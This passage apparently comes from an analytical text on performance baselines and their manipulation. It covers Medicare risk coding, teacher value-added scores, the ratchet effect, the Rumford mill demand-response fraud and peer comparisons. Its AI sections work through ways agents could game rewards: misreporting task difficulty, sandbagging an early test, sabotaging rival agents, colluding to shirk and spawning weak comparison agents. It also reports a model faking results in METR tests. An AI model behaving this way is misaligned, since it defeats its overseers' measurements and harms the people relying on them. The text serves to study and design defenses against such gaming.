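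Medicare's payments for people with a working kidney transplant show how large such an error can be. From the fourth to the 36th month after the operation, Medicare pays private plans a county rate calculated for people without kidney failure, adjusted by a risk score. MedPAC found that in 2023 these payments were 23% higher than the same patients would have cost in traditional Medicare, before any effect of coding or selection. Payments were only 1% higher for patients on dialysis or in the first three months after a transplant, whose rates are based on the costs of dialysis patients. MedPAC treats the 23% as a pricing error, not as evidence that insurers sought out transplant patients, though an insurer that noticed the error would have a reason to seek them out.

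The remedy depends on which weakness an agent exploits. Better statistical methods can correct a model that misuses its features, but no model fitted to the records can distinguish mild from severe diabetes if both are recorded the same way.

### Value-added scores for teachers

Schools use the same method when they judge teachers by their pupils' test results. A *value-added model* predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and other characteristics, and credits the teacher with the average difference. A simple version is

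$$y_{i}=\beta\,y_{i}^{\text{prev}}+\gamma\,x_{i}+\mu_{j}+\varepsilon_{i}$$

Here $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s score this year, $y_i^{\text{prev}}$ is last year's score, $x_i$ stands for characteristics such as age, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything the model leaves out. The term $\mu_j$ is the value added by teacher $j$. If the model predicts an average of 60 points for a class and the class averages 63, the teacher's estimated value added is 3 points, although some of that may be luck.

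A teacher has little chance to misreport last year's scores, because the pupils earned them in someone else's class. But principals and parents influence which teacher each pupil gets. If a principal gives a favored teacher pupils who would have improved anyway, the model attributes their improvement to the teacher.

Rothstein (2010) devised a test for models that estimate teachers' effects on pupils' progress. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect. In data from North Carolina, commonly used models showed large ones. The pupils assigned to different fifth-grade teachers must therefore have already been progressing differently.

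Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) replied with data from a large urban school district, which they linked to parents' tax records. They found that family characteristics missing from the model, such as income, made little difference once the model took pupils' earlier scores into account. They also found that when a teacher with a high score moved to a new school, the average result for the whole grade there rose by about as much as the value-added scores predicted. This should not happen if the teacher's high score came only from being given promising pupils.

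Both findings can be right if principals assign pupils mostly by earlier scores. Fifth-grade teachers would then be linked to their pupils' fourth-grade progress, but a model that includes those earlier scores would correct for much of the sorting. Rothstein later objected that the arrival of highly rated teachers coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were, which would make the teachers' ratings look more accurate than they are.

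The district was not yet using these scores to reward teachers. Chetty and colleagues' results therefore support the model as a measure, but they can't show whether it would stay accurate once teachers had a reason to compete for pupils whom it underestimates.

### Protecting the baseline

An authority can check the records. Medicare accepts a diagnosis only if it comes from a hospital visit or a consultation with a health professional and the patient's medical file supports it. MedPAC says audits of these files have been limited so far, but the available results show significant problems with the supporting evidence.

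An audit deters false records only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false diagnosis brings in $2,400 and auditors check 5% of diagnoses. If the insurer only has to repay the money for the false diagnoses that auditors find, it keeps an average of $2,280 per false diagnosis. To remove the gain, auditors would have to collect $48,000 for each one they find, or apply the error rate from their sample to all the insurer's payments. Neither approach affects selection, because the records of a carefully chosen patient are accurate.

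Some defenses limit which facts can be used to predict the baseline. Without a rule about timing, a hospital can get credit for treating a sicker patient when its own mistake made the patient sick. For example, if a patient's kidneys fail after a badly performed operation, the diagnosis raises the expected risk. The Pennsylvania agency PHC4 therefore changed its bypass report for 1994 and 1995 to count acute kidney failure and cardiogenic shock, a sudden failure of the heart to pump enough blood, only if they occurred before the operation. *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG* reports that hospitals' rankings on risk-adjusted mortality change substantially when the data show which diagnoses were present on admission. However, the hospital usually supplies that information.

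A safer baseline uses facts that the agent does not record. Medicare's risk model doesn't use diagnoses for patients in the first three months after a kidney transplant, so private plans can't raise the payments they receive for these patients by recording more diagnoses. But risk scores for dialysis patients depend on diagnoses, and MedPAC estimates that diagnosis coding will inflate those scores by 9% in 2026.

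However, removing a feature that agents can manipulate makes selecting easier cases more rewarding. If the 40 patients in the hospital example really do have an 8% risk and the model ignores the diagnosis that reveals it, a hospital of average skill can expect 5.6 deaths when the model predicts 4. Its ratio will be 1.4, and it can improve the ratio by refusing those 40 patients. Geruso, quoted by UT Austin, recommends keeping risk adjustment but giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate.

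Medicare also reduces private plans' risk scores directly to correct for coding. The law requires a reduction of at least 5.9%, and Medicare has never exceeded the minimum. For 2026, MedPAC projects that scores will be about 10% too high before this reduction and 4% too high after it.

The same reduction applies to every plan, though plans differ widely in how much they inflate their scores. A plan that inflates its scores by 3% receives 1.03 × 0.941 = 0.97 of the correct payment, while one that inflates them by 20% receives 1.13. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below Medicare's correction, but eight insurers averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare. A uniform correction also does little to change insurers' behavior, because they still keep 94% of the gain from each additional diagnosis.

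A redesign of the model appears to have done more. Medicare phased in a new version, V28, from 2024 to 2026 to reduce the effect of coding differences. MedPAC credits it with lowering coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. The remaining effect of coding on payments fell from 8% in 2024 to a projected 4% in 2026. MedPAC's figure for selection stays at 11% throughout, but MedPAC projected it from data that end in 2023, so it can't yet show whether insurers have responded to V28 by selecting more.

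MedPAC recommends going further, by using two years of diagnoses and excluding those from health risk assessments, then correcting fully for whatever difference remains.

An authority can reduce selection by judging agents on a group of cases they don't choose. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures by refusing to operate on a heart attack patient it had already admitted. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these reports changed who received surgery. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without bypass reports. This is weak evidence for the approach, because California's program began only in the last year of the data and both states based their reports on less detailed records, so the researchers thought the reports unlikely to have much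 influence.

### AI agents that describe their own tasks

An AI agent can be in the hospital's position if it writes the description that a model uses to predict the difficulty of its task. Suppose the software company asks its repair agent to classify each fault before repairing it, and subtracts the usual baseline of 0.9 if the agent calls the fault easy or 0.3 if it calls the fault hard. Honest work still earns at most 0.2 on average, which the agent gets on hard faults, but calling an easy fault hard earns an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

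If the predictor reads the agent's free-text descriptions, those that mention rare timing errors or interactions between several files may happen to lower the predicted chance of success. Reinforcement learning will then make such descriptions more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

Audits can deter false descriptions, as they do for insurers. If the company checks one description in ten, it must deduct more than 4 points for each false one it finds to make repairing hard faults the better choice, because at exactly 4 points the two choices earn the same on average (0.6 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2). The company could instead have a separate program compute the difficulty from the code and the original fault report before the agent sees either. This protects the baseline only if the agent did not write the code, because an agent can make its future repairs look harder by writing needlessly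 complicated programs.

The company can also compare agents, much as Geruso and Layton compared counties. If it randomly assigns faults to several agents to classify, all the agents should report about the same average difficulty. Suppose the predicted success rate averages 0.5 for one agent's descriptions and 0.6 for the other agents'. The company can then add 0.1 to the baselines of faults that this agent describes. Unlike Medicare's uniform reduction, this correction grows with the agent's own exaggeration, so exaggerating more brings no lasting gain on average. The agent could still gain by exaggerating the difficulty of only the faults it will repair itself, so it should not know which those are when it writes the descriptions.

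METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and it measures each task's difficulty by the time skilled people need for it. Because the AI system doesn't supply this measure, it cannot make a task look harder by describing it differently. It can still fake the result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

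## Baselines taken from the agent's own past results

A company that doesn't trust an agent's descriptions of its tasks can compare the agent's results with its own past results. This requires no model of task difficulty and no other agents, and it doesn't disadvantage an agent that always gets hard cases. But a good result raises the baseline the agent has to beat later, which gives it an incentive to hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

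The term comes from the study of planned economies. Soviet ministries commonly set a factory's target by adding something to its previous output. Joseph Berliner, who studied interviews with former Soviet managers in the 1950s, wrote that managers avoided exceeding the plan by much because they feared being given a plan they couldn't fulfill the next year.

### What one more unit of output is worth

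Suppose the agent's reward in period $t$ is its result minus its baseline, $y_t - b_t$. The baseline then moves a fraction $k$ of the way toward the new result:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+k\,(y_t-b_t)$$

With $k=0$ the baseline never changes, and with $k=1$ it always equals the previous result. Now let the agent produce one extra unit today and change nothing else. Its reward today rises by 1. The next baseline is higher by $k$, the one after that by $k(1-k)$, then by $k(1-k)^2$, and so on, as the extra unit gradually drops out of the average. If the agent discounts each period's delay by a factor $d$, these losses are worth

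$$dk+d^2k(1-k)+d^3k(1-k)^2+\dots=\frac{dk}{1-d+dk}$$

Subtracting them from the 1 gained today leaves the value of the extra unit:

$$1-\frac{dk}{1-d+dk}=\frac{1-d}{1-d+dk}$$

With $d=0.9$ and $k=0.5$, an extra repair gains the agent 1 point today and loses it 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and so on in later periods. The losses total 0.82, so the repair is worth only 0.18 points, compared with 1 under a fixed baseline. The agent will therefore put at most 0.18 points' worth of effort into it.

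A more patient agent has a weaker incentive. With $k=0.5$, an extra unit keeps two-thirds of its value if $d=0.5$, but only 2% if $d=0.99$. An agent that doesn't discount gains nothing, because the later losses add up to exactly 1.

Lasting improvements lose just as much of their value. If the agent learns to produce one more unit in every period, its reward is higher by 1 in the first period, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third, as the baseline catches up. With $d=0.9$, the improvement is worth 1.82 in total, compared with 10 under a fixed baseline.

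Martin Weitzman derived this result in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). He used an interest rate $i$ instead of a discount factor, which turns the formula into $i/(i+k)$. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%. Frequent reviews are harmful because they shorten each period, which lowers $i$. If the planner closes half the gap every month instead of every year, $i$ falls to about 0.9% and the value of an extra unit falls from 0.18 to 0.017.

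The value is never negative as long as $d$ is below 1. An agent rewarded this way therefore has no reason to throw away output that takes no effort to produce, but it stops making an effort to produce more. Deliberate failure increases the agent's total reward when the results that set the baseline are rewarded less than the results compared with it. For example, if the first month is an unrewarded trial, an extra unit of output in that month brings no reward and still reduces later rewards by 0.82.

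### Planners who cannot commit to a target

Weitzman took the adjustment rule as given. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, argues that a planner keeps revising targets, even if this discourages effort, because it learns from the results and cannot commit to ignoring what it has learned.

In their model, a firm works for a planner over two periods and knows better than the planner how efficient it is. If the firm produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns that it is efficient and gains by offering it less generous terms in the second. The planner would do better if it promised at the start to ignore the first result and kept that promise. But once it sees the result, it gains by breaking the promise, and the firm knows this. An efficient firm may therefore produce less in the first period to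 look inefficient. The planner can either pay the firm more in the first period to reveal its efficiency, which is expensive, or accept learning little or nothing. The better choice depends on how likely the firm is to be efficient and how much the second period matters.

Under Weitzman's rule, announcing a smaller $k$ would restore part of the incentive. But if the planner is free to change its mind, the agent will respond to the $k$ it expects, whatever the planner has announced.

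### Evidence from schools, shops and a laboratory

It is hard to tell whether a worker with low output is holding back or can't do more. Hugh Macartney found a way to detect holding back in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016). North Carolina paid bonuses to the staff of schools whose pupils' scores rose by more than predicted, based on the same pupils' earlier scores. Unlike a single teacher, a school that teaches the same children for several years produces the scores used to set its later baselines.

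Macartney compared schools that covered different ranges of grades. A high fifth-grade score raises the baseline for the pupils' sixth-grade class, which is in the same school if it continues to eighth grade but in another school if it ends at fifth. The ratchet effect in fifth grade should therefore be weaker in schools that end there.

The formula supports this prediction. If $n$ periods remain after the current one and the agent doesn't discount, an extra unit is worth

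$$1-\big(k+k(1-k)+\dots+k(1-k)^{n-1}\big)=(1-k)^n$$

With $k=0.5$, this is 1 in the last period, 0.5 one period earlier and 0.125 three periods before the last. Macartney found less distortion where schools had less time left with their pupils, as predicted. Further evidence suggested that teachers were adjusting their effort. Schools with different grade ranges can also differ in other ways, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for those differences.

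Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos reported similar behavior in shops in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011). Store managers who had sold well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, when further sales would mostly have raised next year's target. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew paid people for a simple task and let early output influence later pay. Participants restricted their output when their own results counted, but less so when the group's did.

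### Rumford's five days in July

The losses in these cases come from people withholding effort. A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, went further and paid to make its own results worse for a week. The fullest account is in the *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the mill's consultant, issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States.

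ISO New England, the regional grid operator, ran a program that paid large customers to take less electricity from the grid on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. It paid each customer for the amount by which its metered use fell below its baseline, so a customer gained from a baseline that was too high.

The operator calculated a new customer's baseline from its average use over its first five business days. After that, it updated the baseline daily with the latest meter readings, but left out weekends, holidays and any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut use. Leaving out the days with accepted offers protected honest customers from the ratchet effect, since a real cut would otherwise have lowered their baseline and reduced their later payments. It also let a customer whose offers were accepted every day keep its first baseline indefinitely.

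When fully operational, the Rumford mill used about 95 megawatts (MW), and its own generator normally supplied almost all of this. In mid-2007 Richard Silkman, who ran a firm called Competitive Energy Services, suggested a plan to the mill's owners:

1. During the five baseline days, the mill would turn its generator down and buy the missing electricity from the grid.
2. Afterward, it would run the generator as usual, so its use of the grid would fall back to normal and look like a reduction.
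3. Every working day, it would offer a reduction at the lowest price the program allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were usually higher, so the operator would accept and the baseline would stay frozen.

The baseline days were July 24 to 27 and July 30. Shortly before 7 each morning, the mill's grid use rose to between 30 and 45 MW, and at 6 in the evening it dropped back to between 5 and 10 MW. The mill and Silkman expected the extra purchases to cost about $120,000, and Silkman said the program would repay this within a week. On July 31, the mill's first day in the program, the operator paid $36,193. Rumford's share was 85%, so about four such days covered the cost, within the week Silkman had predicted.

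FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled the case against the mill, records that senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate and that Silkman's firm assured them it was. The mill then took part on almost every working day until early February 2008, without generating more electricity or using less than it had before July. Of the $3.34 million the operator paid out, Rumford received $2.84 million, Silkman's firm received $166,841, and the rest went to Constellation, which had enrolled the mill. Rumford's share was about 24 times the expected cost of the five days, and New England's electricity customers paid for all of it.

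A second mill in Maine, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same thing on a smaller scale. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), Lincoln raised its use of the grid from 16 to 19 MW during the baseline days, at a cost of about $10,000, and received $379,016. The operator didn't accept Lincoln's offers on seven days, mostly after Lincoln had missed the deadline, and ordinary readings from those days lowered the baseline. By February, it had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, which removed more than half of the 3 MW that Lincoln had added. A few days of ordinary readings can apparently correct much of the error in an inflated baseline.

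The grid operator chose the same remedy. In January 2008 it told participants that several of them had learned to profit from inflated baselines, and it proposed linking the minimum price to the price of fuel. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) with Lincoln notes that the minimum rose from $50 to $121 within days in February. Offers at that price would fail more often, letting the baseline adjust each time. The program expired in 2012.

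### What counts as normal use

Silkman's firm denied fraud. It argued that nobody could define a normal baseline for a mill whose trade with the grid changed from hour to hour, and that the rules didn't specify how customers should run their own generators during the baseline days. It said the baseline had stayed frozen because of the program's fixed minimum price. It also said the mill had earned its payments by offering capacity and cheaper energy to the grid, much as a nuclear plant receives capacity payments even though it would run anyway.

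The firm also claimed that nobody had been deceived. It said it had explained the plan to Constellation, and that the grid operator had the meter data all along. When the mill's generator failed in November 2007, the operator told the mill to go back to its July baseline.

FERC rejected these arguments. The program paid for reductions, not for capacity, and it required a new customer only to operate as usual during the baseline days. The mill had turned its generator down only during the measured hours, although buying the electricity cost more than generating it. FERC found no purpose for this except to raise the baseline. It also found no evidence that the operator knew how the July baseline had come about. It held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule.

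The objection about normal use would have some force for a customer with erratic demand, because past use then predicts little. It is much weaker for Rumford, whose grid use rose and fell with the hours that counted. However, the findings come from the agency that brought the case, and the dispute ended in settlements.

Rumford settled in March 2013. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million it had received, but because of the mill's bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, only $200,000 more than the mill had received.

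In August of that year, FERC ordered Silkman's firm to pay a penalty of $7.5 million and return its $166,841. It fined Silkman $1.25 million in a separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). In December it went to court to enforce the orders. *Energy Law Journal*'s review of the year's cases, *2021 compliance enforcement* (2021), reports that the two sides settled in November 2020, 13 years after the five days in July. Silkman and his firm agreed to pay $1,475,000 in installments over seven years, without admitting or denying the violations. FERC breaks this down into penalties of $708,159 for the firm and $600,000 for Silkman, plus the $166,841. The total is about a sixth of what FERC originally demanded.

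### Waste gas produced for carbon credits

Some chemical plants inflated their baselines by producing more pollution. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and a ton of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, plants could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas, and the credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy. The baseline was the amount of gas that would otherwise have escaped, so a plant that produced more of it could destroy more and earn more credits.

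A cap based on the plant's past waste removes this incentive, as long as the plant didn't know at the time that its waste would count. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, 2015) reports that, without such a cap, all the Russian projects of this kind raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase. There were only a few such plants, but the timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely. The European Union stopped accepting credits from HFC-23 projects in 2013.

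### AI models judged on their improvement

An AI model faces the same incentive if its reward depends on how far it exceeds its earlier scores and it also benefits from later rewards. Ordinary training often doesn't meet the second condition. A method such as GRPO credits each answer only with its own reward and ignores any effect on later rounds. This corresponds to $d=0$, for which the formula gives an extra unit its full value of 1. The algorithm treats a running average of past rewards as a fixed number, so a developer can use that average as the baseline without creating a ratchet effect.

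The ratchet effect appears when one attempt includes several scored tasks. Suppose the software company gives its agent 20 faults to repair in a single session and rewards each result by how far it exceeds the agent's running average, with $k=0.1$. If the training algorithm credits each action with the undiscounted sum of the rewards that follow it in the session, an extra success on the last fault adds 1 to that sum, while one on the first fault adds only $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14. If the company also deducts from the reward for computing time, training will favor agents that put little work into the early faults.

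Testing an agent before and after practice creates a stronger incentive to underperform on the first test. Suppose an agent can repair 60% of faults at first and 70% after studying the company's code, and its reward is the improvement. It earns 10 points if it is honest, but 40 if it deliberately scores 30% on the first test. As in Rumford's five days, good results on the first test earn nothing and reduce the later reward.

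AI researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models can sandbag during reinforcement learning and so limit what the training changes. An agent would need the same ability to lower its own baseline, though the motive is different. Sandbagging by a model may also be harder to notice than the mill's manipulation of its baseline, because a deliberately failed repair can look like any other failed repair, while Rumford's meter showed a jump at the same hour every morning.

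### What the defenses cost

A planner can restore the agent's incentive by adjusting the baseline more slowly or not at all, but a slow baseline falls behind when circumstances change. Suppose better tools raise every agent's output by another point each period, regardless of effort. In the long run, a baseline that closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between itself and actual output each period stays $1/k$ points too low. The table shows both effects for an agent with $d=0.9$.

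| Fraction of the gap closed each period ($k$) | Value of an extra unit | Unearned reward per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 50 |
| 0 (fixed baseline) | 1 | Rises by 1 every period |

A fixed baseline gives the agent the full incentive to improve, but eventually most of the reward may be for progress the agent didn't cause. If conditions get worse instead, the baseline becomes impossible to reach, and an agent that can refuse the work will do so. Fixing the baseline also gives the agent far more to gain from manipulating its results while the planner is setting it. Rumford's five days of manipulation brought it six months of payments because its baseline was nearly fixed afterward.

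Another option is to let results affect the baseline only after a delay. With a delay of $L$ extra periods, the agent's later losses are multiplied by $d^L$. For $d=0.9$, $k=0.5$ and a delay of five periods, the value of an extra unit rises from 0.18 to 0.52, about the same as with $k=0.1$ and no delay. In this example, the unearned reward is 7 points per period with the delay, compared with 10 with $k=0.1$ and no delay. A delay helps little when the agent is patient. With $d=0.99$, the same delay raises the value only from 0.02 to 0.07.

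The planner can also promise to keep the baseline fixed for a set time. British regulators did this with privatized utilities from the 1980s on. They capped a company's prices, usually for five years, and let it keep whatever it saved until the next review. A company that cuts costs in the first year keeps the savings for five years, but one that cuts them in the last year keeps the savings for only one. Companies therefore have a reason to postpone cost cuts until just after a review.

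Keeping such a promise can be politically difficult because it means letting a company make large profits in public view. In 1995 the electricity regulator reopened price limits it had announced months earlier, and in 1997 a new government took about £5 billion from the privatized utilities through a one-time tax. A contract that the planner cannot change alone makes the promise more believable, but it also keeps the planner from correcting an honest mistake, and it would equally protect an agent that had inflated its baseline before signing. The planner could instead ask the agent to propose its own target, under a payment rule that rewards a truthful answer most, though the agent must still trust the planner not to use that answer against it later.

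None of these measures stops the agent from distorting its results while the planner is first setting the baseline. To prevent that, the planner can use records from before the agent knew they would affect its baseline. Such records existed for the Rumford mill, and Silkman's firm itself argued that Constellation had the mill's earlier meter data. A baseline taken from a normal week in June would have left the mill with almost nothing to sell. But old records work only for an agent that has a history, and only once, because after the first payment the agent knows how its results will be used.

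## Baselines taken from the results of others

The results of other agents can supply a new untainted baseline every period, while an agent's old records can supply one only once. Suppose a contract pays a delivery firm for beating the average punctuality of ten other firms on the same roads. A hard winter lowers the baseline along with the firm's result, and a good year doesn't raise the firm's target for the next year. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. It removes most of the incentive to hold back, but the firm also gains when the other ten do badly.

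### Removing a shared shock

Suppose the result of agent $i$ is

$$y_i=e_i+c+u_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the agent's effort, $c$ is a common shock that affects every agent equally, such as the weather, and $u_i$ is noise that affects only this agent. If the shock has a variance of 9 and the noise a variance of 1, the result has a variance of 10, nine-tenths of which comes from the common shock.

Subtracting the average result of $n$ other agents removes $c$. The other agents' noise remains, but it partly averages out and adds only $1/n$, so the variance of the difference is

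$$1+\frac{1}{n}$$

This is 2 with one other agent and 1.1 with ten. An extra unit of effort still raises the reward by 1, so the agent has the same incentive to work as under a raw outcome reward but bears much less risk.

The agent's effort doesn't affect this baseline. If the company instead averages all eleven results, including the agent's own, an extra unit from the agent raises the baseline by 1/11, so the agent keeps 0.91 of that unit. In the earlier example, where the baseline moved halfway toward the agent's latest result, the agent kept only 0.18. GRPO uses the same arithmetic, but its comparison group consists of answers from one model.

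The comparison can also add noise. If the common shock has a variance of 0.1 and there is only one other agent, subtracting that agent's result raises the variance from 1.1 to 2. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, likewise found that relative pay is better than individual pay when the environment is very uncertain. A company can reduce the added noise by subtracting only a fraction of the others' average. In this model, the fraction that minimizes the variance is the shock's variance divided by the sum of that variance and $1/n$. It is 0.99 in the example with ten other agents and 0.09 in the one with a small shock.

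### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when extra information improves a contract. His *informativeness principle* is that a measure should affect pay if it provides information about the agent's actions beyond what the contract's existing measures provide. If $y$ is the result and $z$ the extra measure, $z$ is useless when

$$P(z\mid y,e)=P(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every level of effort } e$$

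Other agents' results can be useful under this test even though the agent doesn't influence them. Suppose a firm that normally scores 10 scores 7. If the other firms also average 7, the weather is the likely cause. If they average 10, the firm probably made less effort or had bad luck of its own.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) concluded that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information about shocks they have in common: "Competition per se is worthless." If the agents share no shocks, a comparison just adds the others' noise to each agent's reward. This conclusion applies to agents who care only about their pay and effort, but some people also enjoy winning.

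### Yardstick competition

A regulator can apply the same idea to monopolies, which don't compete for customers. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each firm's allowed price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

Suppose three water companies serve different towns, each at a cost of $10 per unit. If the regulator sets each company's price equal to its own cost, a company gains nothing by cutting its cost. Suppose instead that each company's price is the average cost of the other two. A company that cuts its cost to $8 still charges $10 and earns $2 per unit. The other two now have to charge $9, so they lose $1 per unit until they cut their costs too. When all three reach $8, the price is $8 everywhere and customers receive the whole saving.

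Shleifer showed that each firm then cuts costs by the amount that is best for society. The method also works for firms that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences and adjust for them. He gives Medicare as a close example. It pays hospitals a fixed amount per case that depends on the diagnosis, at rates based on average costs across hospitals. But the diagnosis comes from the hospital's own records, so the adjustment brings back the incentive to record more illness.

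### Harming competitors

An agent whose baseline is the average score of $n$ others gains $1/n$ of a point for each point that one of them loses. With a single rival, an attack that makes the rival lose 10 points benefits the agent as long as the agent loses fewer than 10 points itself. With ten rivals, the same attack benefits the agent only if it loses less than 1 point. But a larger group does not reduce the gain from attacking everyone at once. If a repair agent slows down the server on which the others test their work, and each of them loses 2 points, the agent gains 2 points regardless of the group's size.

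Companies that compare their chief executive's performance with other companies' mostly pay according to rank, so overtaking one close rival can raise the executive's pay a lot. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Sabotage* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2021) looked for sabotage by 488 companies between 2006 and 2016. These companies compared themselves with some rivals on share price, and with others only on measures such as profits. Publishing bad news about a rival can lower its share price at once but is less likely to change its profits for the year, so the study compared the two groups of rivals on days when a company issued a forecast of its own earnings.

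On those days, the shares of rivals compared by share price underperformed those of the other rivals by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The effect was strongest for rivals whose performance that year was closest to the company's own, especially near the end of its financial year. It did not appear for rivals that were in the comparison group only in other years. Companies choose which rivals they are compared with, so this was not a randomized experiment, but an innocent explanation would have to account for both when the effect appeared and which rivals it affected.

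The published version, *Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures* (2024), adds that the share prices did not recover afterward, which suggests that the news was true. Investors may even benefit from hearing it, but the companies apparently chose what to publish partly for its effect on their rivals.

ECGI's *Costly Sabotage* describes a more direct form of sabotage, in which companies hired more employees away from the rivals in their comparison group, particularly those who were skilled and long-serving. The hiring increased right after a rival joined the group, and the rival did not poach staff in return. Larger rewards may make sabotage worse. In a laboratory contest, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2011) observed more effort but also more sabotage when the gap between the prizes was wider.

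### Agreeing to do little

If each agent's baseline is the average of all the others' results, the group's residual rewards add up to zero, however hard the agents work. Suppose each agent can add up to 10 points to its result, and each point takes effort worth half a point. An agent then gains 5 points by making the full effort, whatever the others do. But if they all make it, every reward is zero, and each agent ends up 5 points worse off than if nobody had tried.

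If agents agree to do nothing, one that breaks the agreement gains 5 immediately. If the others respond by working at full effort from then on, it loses 5 in every later period compared with keeping the agreement. With a discount factor of $d$, these losses are worth $5d/(1-d)$ today, so the agreement can last if $d$ is at least 0.5.

Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, found that two identical firms facing the same regulator indefinitely have more difficulty sustaining collusion when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. In the example, a bonus of 10 for exposing the agreement raises the gain from breaking it to 15, so the agreement lasts only if $d$ is at least 0.75.

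The results alone may not reveal an agreement. If every agent's effort falls by 10 points, the results look the same as they would after a common shock of −10, and the baseline removes both. A company needs other evidence about conditions, such as weather records, to tell them apart.

### Choosing weak competitors

Suppose a company compares its share return with the average return of ten others, which is 8%. If it drops the best two, which returned 14% each, the average of the remaining eight is 6.5%. The company's relative result improves by 1.5 percentage points, although its own return is the same.

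In *Shifting the Goalposts*, Skovoroda and Bruce (2016) studied how FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London Stock Exchange, changed their comparison groups between 2005 and 2011. They compared the performance of companies that left a group with that of the rest of the group. A significant minority of the firms kept their groups weak by removing stronger performers.

The boards could do this without predicting share prices, because the measured period often began 2 to 10 months before a firm published its list, so a board could drop rivals that had already done well. The effect on pay could be large, since in 31 of the 42 firms that picked their own groups in 2011, executives received none of the shares at stake unless the firm matched the group's median. The bias was smaller in firms with more institutional investors, which have the resources to monitor a board.

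Most comparison groups still seem to serve their purpose. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set* (Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans, 2021) compared the groups that American companies picked for themselves with groups that an algorithm built from companies whose past returns moved together. The companies' own groups explained 54.1% of their later returns, slightly more than the algorithm's 50.0%. However, companies whose groups explained less tended to have picked rivals that were easier to beat, especially where oversight was weak.

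Publishing the peer groups may not stop firms from choosing underperformers. *Performance peer groups in CEO compensation contracts* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Newton, 2020) found that better disclosure had no effect on this tendency.

An agent may be able to choose where it works even if it can't choose its competitors directly. Suppose a repair agent would score 85 in either of two departments with equally hard faults, where the other agents average 80 and 60. Its reward would be 5 in the stronger department and 25 in the weaker one for the same work. If it replaces an average agent, choosing the weaker department helps the company, because it raises results by 25 points there and would raise them by only 5 in the stronger one. If it joins without replacing anyone, the company gains nothing from its choice.

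An AI agent that can start other agents could fill its comparison group with agents that perform poorly. The company can prevent this by assigning the groups itself, at random, before the work begins.

### Difference rewards in teams

Agents that work as a team often produce a single result, so there are no individual results to compare. Giving every agent the team's reward makes them all want the team to succeed, but each agent's reward then depends heavily on what the others did. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a *difference reward*, which subtracts what the team would have achieved if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

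$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i^0,a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ is the action of agent $i$, $a_i^0$ is its default action and $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. The baseline doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so an action that raises $D_i$ also raises $G$. Wolpert and Tumer called one version the *wonderful life utility*. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that it roughly measures how the team's result would change if the agent "had never existed".

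*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared the team's reward with a difference reward on a puzzle in which many agents choose which night of the week to visit a bar that is best when moderately full. When every night counted equally, agents that received the team's reward took 6,500 weeks to learn the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents with a difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Both rewards eventually led to the same solution, but agents learned more slowly from the team's reward because each agent's effect on it was tiny compared with that of all the others.

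A difference reward requires someone to choose a default action and to simulate or estimate what would have happened without the agent's action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids both requirements with a method called COMA. It trains a network, the critic, to estimate the team's future reward for any combination of actions. Each agent's baseline is the average of these estimates over the actions it might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

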